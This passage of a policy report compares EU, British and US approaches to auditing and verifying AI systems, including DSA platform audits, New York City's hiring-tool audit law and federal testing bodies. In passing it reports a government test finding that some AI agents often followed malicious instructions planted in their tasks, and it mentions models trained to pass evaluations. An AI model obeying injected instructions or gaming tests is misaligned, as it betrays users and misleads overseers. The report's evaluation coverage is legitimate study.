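Different rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document each model, explain it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

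A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detailed commitments. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Omnibus makes clear that following the code gives no presumption of conformity. A company can use it as evidence of compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, but the AI Office can still disagree.

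Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from these developers and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. AISI has to ask developers for access, but it has the advantage of often testing models before release, while the EU's powers mainly concern models already on the European market. The AI Office also needs skilled testers to make use of its access, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to provide enough of them, subject to the EU's budget.

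The AI Office also supervises many of the products that developers build on their own models. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening product based on GPT-6.2, the AI Office could inspect OpenAI's European premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties. If a small vendor built a similar product on the same model, a national regulator would supervise it.

### Compulsory audits of the largest platforms

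The EU already requires outside audits under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Auditors check whether these companies meet their duties on illegal content, advertising, children's safety and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see). A platform that rejects an auditor's recommendation has to explain why. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because outsiders previously had no way to verify what platforms reported about themselves.

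In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act, auditors gave negative overall opinions on 18 of 19 services, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. One failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, and auditors found that platforms met most of their duties. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* compares the first round with the second.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
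|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 18 | 19 |
| Findings on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

An article in Compact, a magazine from the accountancy firm KPMG, treats the change as a measurable improvement in compliance. That may be right, but KPMG carries out some of these audits. The article mentions only two other overall opinions for 2025, one positive and one positive with comments, which leaves two of the 23 services unaccounted for. Each year's percentages add up to 100, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion.

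*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY's audit of Facebook under the Digital Services Act (DSA) gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the European Commission was investigating them. EY said the Commission might hold important evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel replies that the DSA contains no such exception, and that these are the duties where an audit matters most. His argument is better, because an auditor can state what evidence was missing and still report what the rest showed.

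Auditors also let platforms define the tests. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions where Meta had them. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling if a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a child. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) found that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram judged this by the user's stated age, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found similar inconsistencies in how auditors and platforms defined terms for recommender systems.

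Testing was often limited. EY, which audited YouTube, reported that the platform separated children from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but published no error rate. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about other platforms. KPMG acknowledged that it couldn't get enough evidence on whether TikTok's controls had changed its recommendations throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged such limits, while other platforms passed despite weak evidence, which gives auditors an incentive to hide their doubts.

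The researchers read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests. They recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithms show these users. The researchers work on this method themselves, but it would answer questions that interviews and documents can't. For example, an auditor could set up accounts that behave like children's and see which adverts appear.

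The platforms' power to choose their auditors may be the most serious weakness. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform managed risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and then replaced it with BDO, which gave no opinion on duties under investigation. Companies change auditors for ordinary reasons too, and AliExpress did so the same year. Even so, FTI's replacement may discourage other auditors from giving negative opinions.

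The audits have still revealed details that platforms had not disclosed. The Facebook report, for instance, shows that a user counts as a "frequent" offender only after seven violations in a year, and that the penalty begins with a 24-hour block. The Commission also investigates platforms itself, and after one such investigation it fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency failures.

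The quality of these audits now also matters for the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, the first step in assessing an AI system built into a very large platform is to look at the platform's DSA risk assessments and audits. If the auditors have declined to give an opinion on the algorithms, the AI Office will learn little from that step.

### The two approaches compared

The EU's rules have more legal force than Britain's. From December 2027 a vendor will have to produce evidence about its CV-screening tool before selling it in the EU, and regulators will be able to punish a false declaration. Britain has no equivalent, although equality and data protection law apply to the tool's use. EU countries have such laws too, and the AI Act adds to them. Supporters of the British approach can argue that laws about outcomes apply to an unfair tool however good its paperwork is, but this is also true in the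 EU.

Britain's approach costs companies less. A vendor there buys assurance when a customer wants it, while every vendor covered by the AI Act has to pay for documentation and procedures, even if its tools are harmless. The expense is hardest on small firms, though the Omnibus lets them use simplified forms. The argument for the EU's approach is that bad tools also harm applicants, who have no say in how much vendors spend on testing.

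Britain has also acted sooner on recruitment tools. The ICO used existing law to find ethnicity filters in them in 2024, more than three years before the EU's rules for such tools begin. European data protection authorities could have done the same. The EU's delays also support the UK government's view that AI standards aren't mature enough for formal certification. But the EU has given its committees a deadline and its vendors a date to prepare for, while Britain's statutory code on automated decisions still seems to be unpublished.

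Neither the UK nor the EU requires an independent check of the CV tool. The EU reserves outside assessment for biometrics, some products and the largest platforms, and the DSA shows that auditors can be timid even when the law requires companies to hire them. A British employer would learn more from commissioning its own bias audit, comparing how the tool treats qualified men and women, than from a European vendor's declaration. Few employers have much reason to commission one, and for people applying to those that don't, the EU's compulsory self-assessment is better than nothing.

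### Selling a British tool in the EU

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the AI Act still covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. For example, the Act would cover a London company that scored CVs on British servers for an employer in Dublin.

The vendor would have to complete the same seven steps as a European one and appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU to hold its documents and deal with regulators. British evidence such as a bias audit or a BSI test could go into the technical documentation, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might make the quality management system easier to build, but none of them would replace the declaration.

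British assessment bodies can't act as notified bodies for the EU. The AI Act allows assessors from other countries to do this work if the EU has an agreement with their country. The post-Brexit trade agreement doesn't provide for this, and no later agreement appears to cover AI. Britain, however, still accepts the CE marking on many kinds of goods.

This hardly affects the CV tool, because its vendor needs no notified body. A British company selling facial recognition or diagnostic software may need one, and would have to use a body that an EU country has designated. That body might still be a British firm's subsidiary, since BSI already runs a notified body for medical devices in the Netherlands.

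## How the United States verifies AI systems

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use tools to screen CVs to commission an independent audit of those tools every year. Britain doesn't require anyone to audit them, and the EU will let vendors assess their own products. In most other respects the United States resembles Britain. It has no general AI statute, its guidance for companies is voluntary, and the federal government tests the most powerful models only if their developers agree. Several states have passed their own AI laws, and the federal government has been trying to stop such laws.

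### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, but not to the tools' vendors. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

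An employer with such a tool has three duties:

- **Audit:** every year, an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.
- **Publication:** the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- **Notice:** the employer must tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

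New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* also lets candidates ask in writing what data the tool collects, and the employer has 30 days to answer. Candidates can request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advert. Employers can be fined for failing to audit, publish or give notice, but not for a bad impact ratio.

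### Three results for one CV tool

If the employer with the CV tool starts hiring in New York and rejects most applicants on the score alone, the law applies. Another employer could buy the same tool, with the same bias, tell its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, and conclude that it needs no audit.

The audit may also measure the wrong thing. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a tool that scores candidates, the auditor has to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median. If 510 of 1,000 men and 390 of 800 women did so, the shares would be 51% and 48.75%.

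| Measure | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 51% | 49% | 0.96 |
| Selected for a recruiter to read | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |

An auditor could satisfy the law by treating this as a scoring tool and publishing the 0.96. But that figure is based on a cut-off the employer doesn't use, since its recruiters read only the top 28% of CVs. If the auditor treated it as a selection tool, the published figure would be 0.83. The law doesn't require the third comparison, although it is the only one below 0.8 and the best indicator of the harm.

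The law also leaves out age and disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without affecting the published result. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What 116 audits contained

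Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, finding 116 in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours, because the city doesn't appear to keep a public list and employers post the reports in different places. Some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% used test data, some of which was useless. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in another every group had the same selection rate.

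The most common problem was missing information. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out. Suppose 200 more people had applied through the CV tool without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be:

200 / (800 + 200) = 20%

The impact ratio would then be 0.67, but the published ratio would still be 0.83. If the tool had selected all 200, the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%.

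Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex. So the law did make some unflattering results public, despite employers' fear of lawsuits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined how many employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York.

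These figures probably overstate how common audits were. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, to which they had added employers whose audits they had already found. They knew of 14 such employers, and a random sample would include about 11 of them on average.

The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, since an employer with no audit on its website may have no tool, consider itself exempt, or still be waiting for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

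Only nine of the study's 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, so nearly 98% were at or above that threshold. The paper also reports that 96% of audit reports had ratios above the threshold, which can't be a share of the 13 different reports it analysed. The later finding that 53% of audits had a low ratio is compatible with the 98%, because these reports contained about 30 ratios each and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

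### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

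That figure counts problems rather than companies, and nobody has established that each was a violation. But such a large difference suggests the city's reviewers did not check carefully. They had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The way the department chose companies was a more basic weakness. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that it took all 32 from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union on published audits. The department therefore could not have caught an employer that had published no audit.

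For those employers, the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Neither account gives the number of test calls, so the 75% could be three calls out of four. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any.

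The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt say the Comptroller found that it did. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

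The city's attitude has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The city does not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144 by early December.

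Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. No law requires anyone to audit the recruiters who replaced the software, and the change benefits applicants only if those recruiters are less biased.

### NIST's voluntary framework

Most American companies that want guidance on AI risk turn to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions:

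- **Govern:** decide who is responsible, what the policies are and how much risk to accept.
- **Map:** describe what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** choose ways to test for the risks, and keep testing.
- **Manage:** deal with the most important risks first, if necessary by withdrawing the system.

An employer following the framework would name someone with authority to switch the CV tool off. It would note that the vendor had trained the tool on past hires, most of them men, and test whether the tool rejected qualified women. If it did, the employer would have it fixed, limit its use or drop it.

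DSIT's guide to assurance is mainly about producing evidence that other people can rely on, while NIST's framework is about how an organisation should manage its own risks, which makes the framework closer to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST offers no certificate, however, so a company that claims to follow the framework may have had no outside check. The framework also doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so a vendor could follow it faithfully and still sell a biased tool.

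The framework is voluntary, but it can have legal consequences. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence is an inexpensive way to encourage good practice, but it rewards companies only for their procedures. British guidance on assurance gives companies no such protection.

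NIST also tests AI models. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. This prevents developers from training their models to pass, provided they don't see the data beforehand.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

NIST also houses the American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign models.

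CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published tests of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI has no comparable way to test an unreleased American model if the company refuses.

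In 2026 the White House took a larger part in testing AI models. President Trump issued an executive order in June, and the government then built on it in talks with AI companies about voluntary standards (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). The order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

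CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the government had not published the framework. Keeping the tests themselves secret may be justified, since hackers could learn from them. Hiding which models the framework covers, or what happens when a model does badly, is harder to justify. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are demanding or just a formality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

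In October the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

Like AISI, CAISI therefore appears to have no legal right to test a model before release. But the US government has more influence than the UK government over companies based in the US, as it showed when it asked them to withhold new models from AISI.

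### Rules for federal agencies

The federal government is stricter about its own AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.

Agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and those inventories are much longer than the ATRS repository. AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things such as jobs and credit. An agency that used the CV tool to decide which applicants a recruiter considered would almost certainly be making high-impact use of it. It would have to follow these minimum practices:

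1. Test the tool before using it, in conditions close to those of actual use.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, its data and its likely effects on people.
3. Monitor its performance and look for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight.
6. Give people a way to appeal.
7. Ask users and the public for feedback.

Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements and must stop high-impact uses that don't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but must report the waiver to OMB.

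The American requirements are more demanding than the ATRS, under which a department could publish a record admitting that it had never tested its tool, though British departments must also follow data protection and equality law. But the American requirements still let an agency check itself, because the independent reviewer of an impact assessment can work for the same agency. Validators in British banks also work for the bank they check, but the banks have an outside supervisor as well.

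In December 2025, OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, which requires agencies buying large language models to get evidence from vendors that the models are truthful and ideologically neutral. Ideological neutrality is at least as hard to measure as fairness. The British government has considered using procurement to demand evidence about AI. The memorandum shows that this approach can work quickly, but also that a government can use it to pursue its own political priorities.

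### What the states require

States have tried to fill the gap Congress has left in AI regulation. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that states were passing narrower laws than before, after governors had vetoed or weakened broader ones.

| Law | What companies must assess or disclose | Outside audit required? | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems, and steps to prevent discrimination | No | Never, because the state repealed it first |
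| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Apparently notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions | Apparently not | January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new frontier models, and serious incidents | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, and serious incidents within 72 hours | No | January 2027 |

Colorado's first act was the nearest American equivalent to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and would have covered the CV tool. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates its repeal and replacement to 14 May 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its results. That approach requires someone to measure the results, but the law appears to have dropped the assessments that would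 have done so.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act also covers only the largest developers, so neither law would affect the vendor of the CV tool.

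*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) also lists California's SB 813 among the laws enacted in 2026. As first introduced, the bill would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI developers on request. Britain has discussed similar schemes for years.

### Federal attempts to stop them

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a draft bill in June that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Congress does not appear to have passed it by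 early December. Depending on its final wording, the bill might leave in place laws on how employers use AI, such as New York City's.

In July the administration made another proposal aimed at state AI laws, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law.

So far a private company has done more than federal pressure to delay enforcement in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and Mills reported in October that enforcement remained suspended even though the state had replaced the act. Federal pressure may still have worked indirectly by making state legislators more cautious, but this effect is hard to separate from lobbying and governors' own doubts.

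### Audits, guidance and lawsuits

Britain has more to learn from the details of New York's law than from the general idea of compulsory audits. Unlike British guidance, the law created a market for auditors and produced over 100 public audits of hiring tools. But it let employers decide whether they were covered, used a measure that can miss serious bias, and relied on a department that rarely checked compliance. A British duty would need to cover any tool that rejects applicants before a person has considered them, require auditors to compare qualified people at the cut-off the employer uses, and put the reports in one repository, for which the ATRS already provides a model.

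British employers can commission a much better audit than New York requires, but they have little reason to. New York's law gives employers some reason to commission an audit, though those that ignored the law have so far run little risk.

Americans also rely more on lawsuits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, whose software screens job applications, could be sued as an agent of the employers that use it. In 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but the case could force Workday to hand over evidence that no audit law has required it to produce.

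A rejected applicant in Britain would find this harder. Employment tribunals have no equivalent of an American class action, and in 2014 Parliament abolished the statutory questionnaire that people could use to get information from an employer before bringing a discrimination claim. Someone who suspects that a CV-screening tool puts women at a disadvantage may never get the statistics needed to show it.

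Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing, just as it discouraged publication in New York. California's employment rules address this by letting courts consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how well it did so, and how it responded to the results, so an employer can't assume that not testing will help its case. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes increasingly complex obligations for employers there. British tribunals could take a similar approach when judging proportionality, and guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission could encourage them to.

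The threat of lawsuits also depends on politics. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results, the kind an impact ratio helps to prove. Private claimants can still bring these cases, though rejected job applicants would struggle to pay for a statistician. The employment lawyers Schwartz and Perry argue that a change in New York State law gives workers a new way to challenge hiring algorithms.
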